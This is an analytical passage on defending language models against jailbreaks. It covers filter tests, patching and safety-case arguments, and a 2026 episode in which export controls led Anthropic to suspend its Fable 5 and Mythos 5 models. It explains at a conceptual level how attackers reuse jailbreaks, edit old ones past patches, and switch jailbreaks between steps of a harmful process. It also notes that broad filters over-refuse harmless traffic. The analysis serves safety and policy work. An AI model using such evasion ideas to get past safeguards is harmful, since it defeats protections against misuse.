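Blocking a jailbreak is harder than blocking one particular text, because the single-jailbreak claim is still true if changing a few words gets the same jailbreak past the block. A filter therefore has to recognise variants it hasn't seen. Sharma and colleagues tested this with jailbreak attempts built from techniques and alterations left out of the filters' training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. No single alteration got answers to all ten test questions.

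Clymer and colleagues suggest testing patches with variants of a jailbreak as well. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes edited copies of it and gives each one to a different red-teamer, to see how far the red-teamers get while the developer patches the system.

Fast patching can remove most of the advantage of reuse. In Clymer and colleagues' test, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after three successful answers, whichever comes first. If every update blocked the jailbreak completely, an attacker with 30 questions would need ten reusable jailbreaks. At 20 hours each, they would take 200 hours, compared with 150 hours for separate jailbreaks. But if an hour of editing is enough to get the old jailbreak past each update, the total is 29 hours. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak before patching it.

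Broader filters can close many gaps at once, but they also block harmless requests. The filters in the first bounty would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have sold the system that produced those good results. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

A defender may be able to stop a process with many steps by blocking just one request against every jailbreak, if the attacker needs that answer and can't get it elsewhere. The claim "every harmful request has a jailbreak" would then be false for the list of steps. Showing only that no jailbreak is universal gives less protection, because the attacker can switch jailbreaks between steps. It is hard to find a step that is both essential and impossible to look up, and then to defend it against jailbreaks nobody has tried.

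### Safety cases and company rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, developers argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, in which case neither claim about jailbreaks matters much. In the second, they accept that the model has dangerous abilities and argue that the safeguards keep people from misusing them.

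Clymer and colleagues' example is of the second kind. They define a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Their argument can hold even if such a jailbreak exists, as long as the developer keeps the expected harm below a threshold and improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month if tests predict that the risk will exceed it.

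Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a weapon project takes time even with full help. They chose the numbers for illustration and call the model a toy. They also assume that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. I find that optimistic, since news of a working universal jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

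They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. For example, a developer can't rely on a month's delay if the attacker needs only an afternoon.

Anthropic used the distinction more explicitly in its strategy for Fable 5. In its June 12 statement, it said it had aimed to make non-universal jailbreaks narrow and universal ones very hard to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the attacks that succeeded. It requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), adds that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when the safeguards stop a request. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 expecting jailbreaks for some requests, and judged that acceptable if each one yielded little harmful information or help.

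The draft severity scale fits this strategy, but breadth is only one of its four scores. The other three measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. If the jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools, the scoring stops and the grade is zero, however many requests it works on. OpenAI's two prizes in 2025 also treated the two claims differently.

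### The order to suspend Fable 5

The US government faced a practical version of this question in June 2026. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department acted after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Its June 12 order covered foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the order, which was the first known use of export controls of this kind.

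The public evidence supports neither the single-jailbreak nor the per-request claim. At most, the Amazon researchers' technique shows that some jailbreak works on some harmful request, and only if the tasks it unlocked count as harmful. Anthropic found that even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. The technique would probably score zero or close to it on the draft severity scale, though Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and had an interest in the result.

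Most of these details come from Anthropic, and the government did not publish its letter. Anthropic gave the researchers' report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, and asked for an opinion. Moussouris read it and thought the technique should never have led to export controls, according to the Ukrainian news article *Заборона антропних моделей урядом США ніколи не була пов'язана з джейлбрейком* (Sizov, 2026).

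The breadth of the jailbreak may not have decided whether the government imposed export controls. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns and said it had damaged trust. That is a reason to doubt how Anthropic would handle a serious jailbreak, even if no one has found one.

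The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.
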